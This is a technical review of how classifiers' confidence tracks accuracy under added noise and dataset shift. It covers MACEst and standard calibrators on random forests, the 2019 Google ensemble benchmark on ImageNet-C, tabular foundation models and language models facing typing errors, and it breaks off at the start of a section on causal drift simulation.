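As inputs move away from the training data, a random forest's confidence settles at a constant level, which may be far too high, whereas a ReLU network's confidence keeps growing. In the 2021 experiment of Green and colleagues, the forest's confidence settled near 50% while its accuracy kept falling to about 10%. They also tested their own remedy, MACEst (model-agnostic confidence estimator), which calculates confidence partly from an input's distance to known data. Its confidence followed accuracy all the way down. The experiment clearly shows how a forest's confidence fails, but it is weaker evidence for MACEst, because added noise is close to an ideal case for a method based on distance.

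### The experiment

Green and colleagues ran the noise test on a random forest and recorded its accuracy and five versions of its mean confidence. The same forest made all the predictions, so there is only one accuracy curve for the five confidence curves.

The raw confidence of a forest is its vote share, the share of trees that vote for the winning class. Four of the five versions turn vote shares into probabilities with a function fitted on clean held-out data:

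- Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve.
- Isotonic regression fits a staircase that never goes down.
- Temperature scaling divides the logits by one constant.
- Dirichlet calibration takes the logarithms of all the class probabilities and fits a weighted sum of them for each class.

MACEst, the fifth version, ignores the vote share and works from the features.

At low noise, all five confidence curves fell along with accuracy. The curves for the four standard methods then levelled off at around 50%, while accuracy kept falling to about 10%, which is what random guessing gives with ten equally common classes. MACEst's confidence also fell to near 10%. Green and colleagues write that beyond σ = 2 only MACEst would have indicated that the model was getting worse.

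Green and colleagues don't name the dataset, and neither does the guide to the released software, Oracle's *MACEst (Model Agnostic Confidence Estimator)*. Of the seven datasets in their other experiments, only MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) have ten classes, so it was probably one of these. Without the dataset, σ = 2 is hard to interpret. For images, they usually replace the pixels with principal components, which are weighted sums of the pixels. The components have quite different spreads, so noise with σ = 2 could be large for one and small for another. They also describe the noise as added "consecutively", which may mean that it accumulated from round to round and that the true levels were higher. Neither problem affects the main result, because stretching the horizontal axis wouldn't remove the plateau, but the plateau may not start at σ = 2 elsewhere.

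### Why the forest's confidence levels off

A decision tree passes a row through a series of comparisons, such as whether feature 7 is above 1.3, until the row reaches a leaf, which determines the predicted class. Training places these thresholds between values that occur in the training data. If the highest threshold for a feature is 2.8 and the other features stay the same, values of 3, 30 and 3,000 all take the same path through the tree and get the same prediction.

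This determines the limit of the confidence curve. At very high noise, almost every feature lies above its highest threshold or below its lowest, and the forest's output depends only on which. With d features there are 2ᵈ combinations of "very high" and "very low", all equally likely, and the forest has a fixed vote share for each. Mean confidence therefore tends to the average of these vote shares, after any calibration. Accuracy tends to 1/K for K equally common classes, as it does for a ReLU network.

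The argument explains the plateau, but not why it is as high as 50%. If 100 trees voted independently and at random among ten classes, the winning class would receive only about 15% of the votes. But the trees in a forest learn from overlapping samples of the same data and tend to use the same informative features. An extreme value of such a feature probably sends many of them to leaves of the same class, so they agree even when the value is only noise.

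Calibration can make this worse. In a ten-class problem, a class with 30% of the votes may be well ahead of the other nine. Suppose the forest is right on half of the clean rows with a vote share of 0.3. A calibration function that is accurate on clean rows then turns 0.3 into 0.5. It does the same for noisy rows, although the forest may be right on only 10% of the noisy rows with that vote share. No function of the vote share can be accurate for both kinds of row, because its input is the same for both.

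Green and colleagues argue more generally that a classifier's confidence depends on where a row lies relative to the decision boundaries, not on how similar the row is to the training data. In their example of two classes arranged in a spiral, the model remains highly confident far from any training point.

### How MACEst calculates confidence

MACEst is meant to capture two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, and collecting more data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant data. MACEst estimates the first from the classifier's errors on similar rows and the second from the distance to those rows.

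MACEst needs four separate sets of labelled data: one to train the classifier, one to supply the similar rows, one to fit its own parameters and one for testing. The similar rows shouldn't come from the training set, because a classifier is usually more accurate on rows it has already seen. Oracle's example has 20,000 rows, of which only 6,800 are used to train the forest. Another 6,600 supply the similar rows, and fitting and testing use 3,300 each. The calculation for a new row x then has six steps.

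1. For each class, find the k known rows of that class that are closest to x. Oracle gives the example of a classifier for cats and dogs that receives a picture of a poodle. MACEst would find the k most poodle-like cats and the k most poodle-like dogs.
2. Calculate the local error ε for each class: count the classifier's wrong predictions on these k rows, each divided by the row's distance from x.
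3. Calculate the distance term D = d₁ + d₂/2 + … + dₖ/k, where d₁ is the distance to the closest of the k rows, d₂ the distance to the next, and so on.
4. Combine the two into an uncertainty score for each class, u = αε + βD.
5. Divide each class's score by the average score over all classes, which gives a relative score r.
6. Apply a softmax to the negative relative scores, so that the confidence in class c is exp(−r꜀) divided by the sum of exp(−r) over all classes.

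MACEst uses the same weights α and β for every row and sets them to minimise the ECE of the predicted class on the third set of data.

A simple example has two classes, one neighbour from each and only the distance term (α = 0, β = 1). If the distances are 1 and 4, dividing each by their average of 2.5 gives relative scores of 0.4 and 1.6, and the confidence in the nearer class is 1/(1 + exp(−1.2)) = 0.77. With 50 features, noise at σ = 2 typically moves a row by about 14. If the distances become 14 and 15, the relative scores are 0.966 and 1.034, and the confidence falls to 0.52.

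Confidence would fall with other numbers too, as long as β is positive. The distances from x to two known rows can't differ by more than the distance between those rows. As x moves away, both distances grow without limit while their difference stays bounded, so the relative scores all approach 1 and the confidence approaches 1/K. Hein and colleagues proved the opposite for ReLU networks. If β = 0, only the local errors count, and their ratios can remain unequal at any distance. MACEst fits β on clean data, where distances may vary little, so a developer should check the fitted value before relying on this fall in confidence.

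The published formula for the local error counts correct predictions, although the text says it counts incorrect ones. As printed, the formula would make MACEst less confident where the classifier is more accurate, so this is presumably a misprint.

The other problem is that the printed steps can't produce high confidence. Dividing by the average in step 5 makes the relative scores add up to the number of classes and cancels any weight common to α and β. Even if the nearest class has a score of zero, its confidence can't exceed 0.88 with two classes or 0.25 with ten. Yet Green and colleagues report an ECE of 0.005 on MNIST, where their forest was right about 95% of the time. If confidence couldn't exceed 0.25, the ECE would be at least 0.70. The software must therefore include a step missing from the description, most likely one that multiplies the relative scores by another constant. In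 the two-class case, a constant of 5 would give confidences of 0.998 and 0.59 instead of 0.77 and 0.52. Confidence would still approach 1/K as noise increases, but a larger constant would mean that it takes more noise to get there.

### Clean data, pure noise and trust scores

On clean data, MACEst had no general advantage. Green and colleagues compared the five methods on the seven datasets, and the error intervals often overlapped. On MNIST, MACEst had a lower ECE than temperature scaling (0.007) and Platt scaling (0.020). On a collection of newsgroup messages, its ECE was 0.051, against 0.029 for isotonic regression. They attribute the weaker text results to their simple measure of similarity, and conclude that any of the methods will probably be adequate if future data resemble the training data.

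The case for MACEst therefore depends on unfamiliar data. Besides adding noise to real rows, Green and colleagues tested inputs of pure noise. They trained a forest on 50 principal components of MNIST digits and had it classify 10,000 images with random brightness in every pixel. For the standard methods, most confidences were above 0.5, and about 30% were above 0.8. MACEst gave almost no high confidences, and many were near 0.1, the appropriate value for an image that shows no digit.

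Green and colleagues also compared each confidence with a trust score, a measure from *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018). The score is a row's distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one, divided by its distance to the predicted class. A score of 2 means that the row is twice as close to the predicted class as to the nearest other class, and a score of 1 means that the two are equally close. Jiang and colleagues found that high scores identified correct predictions, and low scores wrong ones, more precisely than the classifier's own confidence did. The score isn't a probability, and it doesn't account for randomness in the labels. It works best with a small or moderate number of features, according to Alibi's software guide *Trust Scores applied to MNIST*, which compresses the images before calculating distances.

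On the noise images, 95% of the trust scores were at most 1.05. The table gives the rank correlation between trust scores and confidence. This correlation is 1 if both rank the predictions in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Method | Clean MNIST digits | Pure noise |
|---|---|---|
| MACEst | 0.964 | 0.841 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.814 | 0.108 |
| Platt scaling | 0.803 | 0.085 |
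| Isotonic regression | 0.797 | 0.056 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.773 | 0.089 |

MACEst's confidences correlate highly with the trust scores largely because both methods compare distances to the nearest rows of each class. The correlation is therefore weak support for Green and colleagues' conclusion that MACEst remains trustworthy. The order of the images also has little practical meaning here, because none of them has a correct class and nearly all the trust scores lie in a narrow range. The level of confidence is better evidence, because the standard methods often gave these images confidences above 0.8 and MACEst didn't.

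The 10,000 noise images are also less varied than they appear. Each principal component is a weighted sum of hundreds of pixels, so independent pixel noise mostly cancels out. The images therefore probably form a fairly tight cluster in the 50-feature space, close to where a plain grey image would lie, and the test covers only a small part of the space outside the training data.

### Would only MACEst reveal the change?

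Green and colleagues suggest that MACEst users retrain their model when mean confidence falls below a chosen level. If the forest in the noise experiment started with a calibrated confidence of about 95%, and its owner set the level at 80%, all five methods would have triggered retraining. The standard methods' early fall to 50% is a clear warning, but their curves then flatten, so mean confidence is the same whether accuracy is 40% or 10%. That difference matters for some uses, because a ten-class model with 40% accuracy might still be useful for suggesting categories to a human reviewer, while one with 10% accuracy is useless.

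The early warning is stronger when the plateau is further below the model's confidence on clean data. The gap was large here because the problem has ten classes and the forest was probably very accurate at the start. With two classes, mean confidence can't go below 50%, and on a hard problem it may start at only 70%. If it then levels off at 65%, the total fall is five points, which an owner could easily miss or put down to chance. The paper's claim would be much more convincing for a forest of that kind.

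A monitor that uses only the input features could detect the noise even when the classifier's confidence gives no warning. At σ = 2, the variance of a standardised feature rises from 1 to 5, so a simple check on variance would reveal the change. MACEst would still be more useful than such a check if its confidence estimated accuracy as well under other kinds of change as it did here.

There is reason to doubt that it would. Independent noise on every feature moves nearly every row away from the known data, which is the distance MACEst measures. The noise also destroys information about the class, so accuracy falls as distance rises. Other changes can affect one without the other. In the Frouros example, noise on the two uninformative features left a decision tree's accuracy unchanged. MACEst with an ordinary distance measure would include all of that noise in the distance and become less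 confident without good reason. Green and colleagues acknowledge that MACEst doesn't account for the importance of features and leave this to future work.

Concept shift causes the opposite error. If a recession makes defaults more common but the applications look the same as before, their distances to known rows don't change. MACEst still counts errors using the old labels, so its confidence stays the same while accuracy falls. A developer could correct this by adding recent labelled rows to the set of neighbours, but with enough recent labels they could also measure accuracy directly.

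The choice of competitors also favours MACEst. The other four methods all start from the same vote shares, so they have the same weakness. The experiment doesn't include another method that responds to unfamiliar inputs, such as a deep ensemble (several neural networks whose predictions are averaged) or the trust score with a fitted calibration curve. It therefore supports using some information about the features, but doesn't show that MACEst is better than these alternatives. A later method, from *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022), combines a row's similarity to its neighbours in each class with the classifier's own output.

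### Gradient boosting and tabular foundation models

Many developers now prefer gradient boosting to random forests for tabular data. A boosted model adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. XGBoost is a widely used version. A boosted model's confidence must also level off, since every tree gives a constant output beyond its last threshold. The plateau can be higher than a forest's, because a boosted classifier adds its trees' outputs to form a logit instead of averaging them. If each of 100 trees adds 0.05 to the logit in some outer region, the total is 5 and the confidence is 99.3%.

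Recent work gives only indirect evidence of how high the plateau is in practice. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) compares forests with XGBoost and other models on 30 real datasets and ranks forests among the best for calibration, but on clean data. *Robust Taxi Fare Prediction Under Noisy Conditions* (2025) reports that XGBoost lost only a little accuracy and calibration on noisy data. However, it predicts fares, not classes, and it compares clean and noisy data without increasing the noise in steps.

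The main new competitors are tabular foundation models such as TabPFN, which are neural networks pre-trained on a very large number of mostly synthetic datasets. A developer gives the network the labelled training rows together with the new rows, and it predicts the new rows' labels in a single pass without changing its weights.

Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN cope well with some kinds of noise. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), adding meaningless features to 49 classification datasets lowered TabPFN's mean score from 0.854 to 0.845 and XGBoost's from 0.828 to 0.821. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) found that TabPFN's performance on synthetic data stayed high despite irrelevant features, correlated features and mislabelled rows. In *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026), TabPFN beat the classical methods more often after 10% or 20%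 of the training labels were corrupted.

None of these is a noise test as defined here. The model can learn to ignore a feature that is already meaningless in the labelled rows, and it may be able to use the same rows to discount wrong labels. In the noise test, the labelled rows are clean and a feature becomes uninformative only afterwards, when the model has no way to detect the change. *TabTune* (2025), a paper on a software library for these models, mentions early signs that they are better calibrated than classical ensembles, but describes their behaviour under shift and noise as "not yet fully characterized".

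Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested how nine models handled real shifts when predicting loan repayment, lead in children's blood, and voter turnout. The test rows came from groups that the labelled rows didn't represent well, such as Southern US states in the turnout task. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one. ROC-AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060, depending mainly on the type of shift, although their breakdown by type of pre-training includes a few small gains. Models that did better on familiar data generally did better on shifted data too, but their losses weren't smaller. ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so these results would be the same even if every model were far too confident.

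Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) worry in *When to Trust a PFN* that such models can fail silently, and propose an alarm that needs no labels for the new data. They take a batch of new rows and a small set of familiar, labelled rows called the anchor. They then briefly retrain the decoder, the last part of the network, to contradict its own predictions on the new batch while remaining correct on the anchor. These two aims conflict when the new batch is familiar, so the error on the anchor stays high. They interfere less when the batch is sufficiently unfamiliar, and the error ends up lower. Repeating the procedure with batches known to be familiar gives a baseline, and an anchor error unusually low compared with that baseline sets off the alarm.

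The alarm from Nguyen and colleagues is meant to distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones, which MACEst doesn't do. Across 14 datasets and two models, TabPFN and TabICL, it did at least as well on harmful shifts as 15 existing methods and had the best trade-off on harmless ones. Its signal grew with the drop in the model's performance rather than with the size of the shift. With a 5% target for false alarms and 99 baseline batches, the false-alarm rate is guaranteed to be at most 6%. But the main results used learning rates chosen using data known to be shifted, which a user wouldn't have, and Nguyen and colleagues note that the guarantee doesn't cover this procedure.

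Their proof that the anchor error falls applies only to extreme shifts, and they checked its condition on ten benchmarks and found that it held on none. The interference between the two aims still weakened under shift on nine of the ten. For moderate shifts, they explain informally that the model is less confident on unfamiliar rows, so its predictions are easier to overturn. A model that stayed confident while its accuracy fell, like the forest on its plateau, would weaken this effect, and the alarm might then be least sensitive when its user most needs it.

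## Images, text and advertising data under graded shift: Google's 2019 benchmark

The MACEst experiment tested one random forest and left out deep ensembles. Two years earlier, researchers at Google had published a much broader test on neural networks that included ensembles. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared seven ways of obtaining a confidence on images, text and advertising data, making the inputs worse in steps. Calibration deteriorated with every method as the shift grew. Averaging several networks usually limited the damage best, while temperature scaling helped with small shifts and much less with large ones. By contrast, some newer image models are underconfident on clean images, and their calibration error shrinks as the images get worse.

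### ImageNet-C and its severity scale

The damaged photographs came from ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made this dataset by applying 15 kinds of damage to the validation images of ImageNet:

- noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise (which imitates the randomness of light itself) and impulse noise (which turns scattered pixel values fully dark or bright)
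- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: low contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each kind of damage comes in five severities, which gives 75 damaged versions of the validation set. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on any of them, because a network trained on a particular kind of damage would look more robust than it is. They supply four extra kinds for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. Ovadia and colleagues used 16 kinds, including Gaussian blur.

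For Gaussian noise, the procedure is the noise test on pixel values between 0 and 1, with the result clipped to the same range. The software library YAMLE contains an adapted copy of the original code with the settings for each severity:

| Severity | Gaussian noise σ, ImageNet | Gaussian noise σ, CIFAR-sized images | Impulse noise, share replaced, ImageNet | Contrast remaining, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
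| 1 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 3% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 6% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 9% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 17% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 27% | 5% |

ImageNet pixel values have a standard deviation of roughly 0.225, so the five noise levels range from about 0.36 to 1.7 standard deviations. A small image at severity 5 receives less noise than a large one at severity 2, so severity 5 results on the two datasets are not comparable.

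Severities aren't comparable between kinds of damage either. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, visibly loses accuracy from severity 3 with Gaussian noise but only from severity 4 with shot noise. To make the kinds comparable, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network, on the same damaged images.

The scale stops near the point where the original labels become doubtful. *SwordBench* leaves out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object. *ConwayNet* (2026), by contrast, extends the Gaussian series to σ = 1.2. Clipping sets about 19% of mid-grey values to exactly 0 or 1 at σ = 0.38, and about 68% at σ = 1.2.

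Hendrycks and Dietterich checked only whether the predicted classes were correct. Their ResNet-50, a network with 50 layers, got 23.9% of clean images wrong, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet, but damaging the images added about as many errors for both networks. Years of progress on clean images had barely reduced the loss of accuracy on damaged images. Ovadia and colleagues then asked whether confidence falls when accuracy does.

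### The methods

Their seven methods all start from an ordinary neural network:

- Plain softmax takes the highest probability that a single network gives to any class.
- Temperature scaling adjusts that network's confidence, with the temperature fitted on clean validation data.
- Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units, as developers often do during training, and averages the probabilities over many such passes (128 for the photographs).
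- A deep ensemble averages the probabilities of ten networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights.
- Stochastic variational inference (SVI) learns a probability distribution for the weights and averages the predictions over draws from it.
- Last-layer dropout and last-layer SVI do the same for the final layer only, which is much cheaper.

A full ensemble of ten networks takes ten times as much compute to train and run as a single network. Temperature scaling adds almost no compute, which is a large part of its appeal.

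### Results on images

Ovadia and colleagues began with MNIST digits that they rotated or moved sideways by growing amounts. All the methods lost accuracy at a similar rate, but the quality of their predicted probabilities differed much more. SVI was the least accurate on clean digits but had by far the best probabilities under heavy shift, because it was less confident in general and less often confidently wrong. The MNIST results did not predict performance on the other datasets well. SVI was hard to get working on larger problems, and the ImageNet results include only its last-layer version.

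The main test used a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one for ImageNet. Applying 16 kinds of damage at five severities produced 80 damaged versions of each test set. The table gives the median ECE over these versions and the upper quartile, which a quarter of them exceed.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
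| Plain softmax | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| SVI | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Last-layer SVI | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |

If a network is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its confidence gap. Networks of that period were usually overconfident. Assuming overconfidence in every bin, an owner who used the plain CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence to estimate its accuracy would have been at least 29 points too optimistic on a quarter of the damaged test sets. With the ensemble, the figure would have been 11 points, which is much better but still too much for many uses.

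Temperature scaling did well where the shift was mild. On CIFAR-10 its lower-quartile calibration error was 0.022, better than the ensemble's 0.031, and it cut the plain network's median error by more than half. At the upper quartile it removed 38% of the plain network's error on CIFAR-10 and 21% on ImageNet, while the ensemble removed 62% and 68%. A developer who compared the two methods on clean or slightly damaged images could easily have picked the one that did worse under heavier shift.

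On CIFAR-10, the last-layer methods were about as badly calibrated as the plain network. Kristiadi and colleagues later proved that uncertainty in the last layer can keep confidence below 1 far from the training data, but this doesn't guarantee good calibration on blurred photographs.

These quartiles pool all kinds and severities of damage, so the upper quartile isn't a figure for severity 5, and the worst cases may differ between methods. The ranking of methods is more convincing than any single number because it is much the same on both datasets. Ensembles were also the most accurate method under shift, so their better calibration didn't come with worse predictions.

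### Why averaging lowers confidence, and where it stops working

To test whether the ensemble's success came from its greater capacity, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the single networks. This improved neither accuracy nor calibration under medium and heavy shift. An ensemble of five networks was enough to give most of the benefit of ensembling.

Disagreement among the networks probably explains this. Training forces them all to give similar answers on familiar images but constrains them much less on unfamiliar ones, where their random starting weights affect the predictions. Suppose five networks sort pictures into cats and dogs, each with a confidence of 0.9. If all five answer "cat", the average probability of "cat" is 0.9. If three answer "cat" and two answer "dog", the average falls to (3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1)/5 = 0.58, even though each network is still 0.9 confident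 in its own answer.

Averaging the networks' probabilities cannot make an ensemble's confidence higher than the mean confidence of its members, because the average probability of any class is at most the average of the members' highest probabilities. The ensemble's confidence equals that mean only if all members give the same class the highest probability. If the members are already calibrated on clean data and disagree on some images, the ensemble will tend to be underconfident there.

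Averaging doesn't help when the networks make the same mistake. In the one-feature example, every network trained on enough clean data would learn the same rule, sigmoid(2x). Ten of them would give the same predictions, so the ensemble would be exactly as overconfident under noise as a single model. Real networks share their training data and usually their design, so some of their errors under noise will be the same too.

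The ensemble's confidence also has a floor very far from the training data. There, each ReLU network's confidence tends to 1, so the ensemble's confidence becomes the share of networks that vote for the winning class, similar to the plateau of a random forest. Even if ten networks voted independently and at random among ten classes, the winner would get about 27% of the votes on average, while the right confidence would be 10%. The floor is higher if the votes are correlated.

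Temperature scaling fails on damaged images because the temperature is fitted on clean ones. Two networks can give the same confidence on every clean image and quite different confidence on noisy images, so they cannot be distinguished using clean validation data. Fitting a temperature adjusts average confidence to match accuracy on clean images. The right average confidence on damaged images depends on how much the damage reduces accuracy, so the correct temperature changes with the damage, as it did with the noise level in the one-feature example.

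### Advertising data with scrambled categories

The third large dataset came from the advertising company Criteo. Each of its 37 million rows describes an advertisement shown to a user, with 13 numerical and 26 categorical features, and the label records whether the user clicked. Gaussian noise can't be meaningfully added to categories, so Ovadia and colleagues gave each categorical value a set probability of being replaced by a random one, and raised that probability in steps. The probability sets the noise level, as σ does for Gaussian noise. They meant this to roughly imitate live data, in which categories appear and disappear over time.

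If the replacements are independent, even a probability of 5% changes at least one of the 26 values in about 74% of rows. At 75%, a typical row keeps six or seven of those values, along with the 13 numerical features, which this test doesn't alter. As with measurement noise, a given value becomes weaker evidence of a click, so P(y | x) changes as well as P(x).

Temperature scaling made calibration worse here. Its ECE was higher than the plain network's at the lower quartile (0.055 against 0.041), the median (0.113 against 0.097) and the upper quartile (0.149 against 0.135). This is probably because the network was slightly underconfident on clean validation data. The fitted temperature would then be below 1 and raise every confidence, including those on scrambled rows, where the network was already too confident.

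The ensemble's median ECE was 0.100, no better than the plain network's, and dropout had the best at 0.085. But the ensemble ranked clicks above non-clicks more reliably at most levels of replacement, and its median Brier score was 0.366 against 0.385. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes, so it rewards both calibration and informative predictions. Above a replacement probability of about 60%, dropout overtook the ensemble on that score too. "Ensembles are best" therefore summarizes the photograph results fairly but describes the whole benchmark less well.

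### Text and genomes

For text, Ovadia and colleagues trained a small network on ten of the 20 topics in a collection of newsgroup messages, then tested it on messages from the other ten and on sentences from an unrelated collection. None of these inputs had a correct answer among the ten training topics, so an ideal network would have been less certain about them. Only the ensemble was consistently less certain on the messages with new topics. Temperature scaling made little difference. Ovadia and colleagues also mixed the unfamiliar inputs with familiar messages and measured accuracy among predictions above each confidence level. Ensembles were clearly best there too.

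A similar test used DNA sequences. Networks trained to recognise ten kinds of bacteria were tested on a mixture of these and 60 kinds that were not in the training data. Ensembles again did best, but fewer than 65% of their predictions with a confidence of 0.9 or more were correct.

### Newer image models start out underconfident

Some of the 2019 conclusions do not hold for newer networks. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, ran six networks on all 19 kinds of ImageNet-C damage at five severities. ECE rose with severity, as in 2019, for three older designs (ResNet, the Vision Transformer and the Swin Transformer), but fell for three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA).

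The newer networks were underconfident on clean images. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while the less accurate Vision Transformer (81.8%) had an ECE of only 0.038. Damage still lowered accuracy more than it lowered confidence, but because confidence started below accuracy, this brought the two closer together. For example, if damage lowered a network's accuracy from 86% to 50% and its mean confidence from 77% to 50%, the confidence gap would go from −9 points to zero. Confidence would still have fallen by only 27 points while accuracy fell by 36, so a monitor that used the fall in confidence to estimate the loss of accuracy would underestimate it, even though calibration had improved.

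The same example shows why temperature scaling can make calibration worse. Calibrating this network on clean images requires a temperature below 1, which raises its confidence to 86%. If confidence on the damaged images rises by a similar amount, the network ends up nine points too confident there. Hekler and colleagues found this effect in EVA, where temperature scaling increased ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5. On clean images, however, it reduced ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016. The 2019 warning about calibrating on clean data still holds, and it is stronger for these networks because the correction can be worse than none at severities where the older networks still gained from it.

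This behaviour doesn't always carry over to other image data. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt, BEiT and two older designs on about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions and damaged the test images in 15 ways. ECE rose with the error rate for every design, including the newer ones. They attribute the good behaviour on ImageNet to pretraining on huge numbers of similar images, but they didn't test this by varying the pretraining. A clinic with a few thousand images of its own should probably expect the 2019 pattern.

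The case for ensembles has held up better. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models for eight tasks, from recognising animals to grading mammograms, and tested them on natural shifts such as a new scanner. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether ensembles are better calibrated than their members. Here, ensembles of three were better calibrated than their members under shift, whichever calibration method they used. Temperature scaling worked best under shift when applied to each member before averaging. Applying it after averaging gave better calibration on familiar data, because the temperature can then undo the drop in confidence that averaging causes.

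Roschewitz and colleagues also found two improvements that the 2019 benchmark didn't include. Models fine-tuned from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data, were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch. Adding unrelated pictures of textures to the data used to fit the temperature, about one for every ten ordinary images, also helped single models. The texture pictures belong to none of the classes, so they push the temperature up. However, adding them often worsened calibration on familiar images and tended to harm ensembles.

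Methods built for shift have a mixed record. Roschewitz and colleagues found that they didn't necessarily beat simpler ones. *TrustMix* (2026), a more recent proposal, fits its correction on clean data only and tests it at severity 5 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with networks that include a Vision Transformer. It reports the lowest ECE, or a statistical tie for the lowest, in every case. Other methods sometimes did better on log-likelihood, which penalises a low probability for the correct class. It would be good to see an independent comparison before relying on TrustMix.

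Which network looks better can depend on the measure used. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) changed the brightness of 1,000 ImageNet photographs in steps of 10%, from −50% to +50%. A Vision Transformer scored better than a ResNet at every step on one measure of calibration error, but on another measure the better network varied with the brightness.

### Language models and typing errors

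Developers increasingly use language models as classifiers, for example to sort messages or to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Gaussian noise can't be added to text or to categories, so testers corrupt a growing share of the letters or words instead. *Noise-Response Calibration* (2026) gives a formula for this. Each word is selected with probability α × p_max, where α runs from 0 to 1 and p_max is the highest rate the tester allows. The procedure then drops the selected word, swaps two neighbouring letters, replaces a letter with one from an adjacent key, or makes an insertion or deletion. The tester checks whether the model's judgments get worse as α grows, as they should if the model is using the text.

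*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) comes closest to repeating the 2019 comparison. It applies three types of writing variation, each at two intensities, to 4,200 French texts. Accuracy and the quality of the probabilities both fell as the intensity increased, consistent with Ovadia and colleagues' results. Larger models kept more of their accuracy, but the quality of their probabilities didn't consistently decline less, so a buyer who chooses a larger model for its robustness may not find its errors easier to detect.

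Surprisingly, temperatures fitted on the original texts also worked on the altered ones. This doesn't contradict the 2019 result for small shifts, since a few typing errors may well be a small shift for a language model whose training text presumably contained many of them. Restoring the text first and then applying the temperature gave the best probabilities. This is practical for spelling errors, but a pixel that noise has pushed to pure white can't be restored in the same way.

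*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested small language models that make quick decisions without written reasoning. When 20% of characters had typing errors, a model with 0.8 billion parameters lost 10 points of accuracy on a sentence-comparison task and changed 17% of its decisions. Two models with 4 and 9 billion parameters changed 8.3%, and another with 9 billion changed 5%. The smallest model's expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 0.030, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.09, so its calibration may not have changed.

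In the same paper, noise may have improved calibration in one case. One of the test sets, HANS, consists of sentence pairs that catch models relying on words shared between the two sentences. On one type of decision, typing errors lowered accuracy by 13 points and raised ECE by 0.069. On another, ECE fell by 0.014, although chance could explain so small a change. The paper's explanation is that misspelled words no longer match, which disrupts the misleading shortcut. The models were already badly calibrated on HANS without typing errors, and this mattered more than the noise at every model size.

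Monitoring also depends on whether confidence identifies fragile decisions. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) searched for typing errors that would reverse a model's decisions on 200 English and 200 Portuguese texts. A few errors were often enough, and the model's confidence on the clean text did not predict how few were needed. Because these errors were chosen to do damage, the result is little guide to how often ordinary typing would reverse a decision. The paper also tested random errors. Fine-tuning on clean labels had put one model ahead of a rival by 2.3 points in Portuguese and 1.2 in English, but with random errors the difference ranged from 0.5 points ahead to 2.7 behind.

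*Unsure but Certain* (2026) used 400 school mathematics problems to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones in LLaDA, a language model that fills in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. On clean problems, a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 66.6% of the time (chance is 50%). Real human misspellings lowered this to 63.3%, and swapped letters, which could also garble the numbers, lowered it to 57.5%. Accuracy was 76.5% with the misspellings and 37% with the swaps, so confidence was least informative where the model failed most often. A separate readout of the model's internal state recovered some of the missing information, raising the figure for misspelled problems to 78.1%, above the 66.6% that the model's own confidence reached on clean problems.

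## Simulated noise compared with real and modelled drift

A noise test helps a developer only if added noise affects the model in the same way as the changes that occur in use. Noise is a good imitation of instruments becoming less precise, but a poor one of a move to a new population, many features changing together, or the same features coming to indicate a different label. In the last case, accuracy can fall while confidence stays the same, even if the two matched closely in the noise test.

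### Weakening one link in a causal model

Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, object that noise breaks the links between features, so a classifier fails on rows that could never occur. They instead change the process that generates the data. In their example, an XGBoost classifier uses 22 answers from a survey on mental health among technology workers to predict whether a respondent has sought treatment. Its most important input by far is whether a mental health condition interferes with the respondent's work.

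The simulation has four steps:

1. An algorithm infers from the survey which variables influence which others. Lafrance and colleagues add some constraints by hand, for example that treatment influences none of the other answers.
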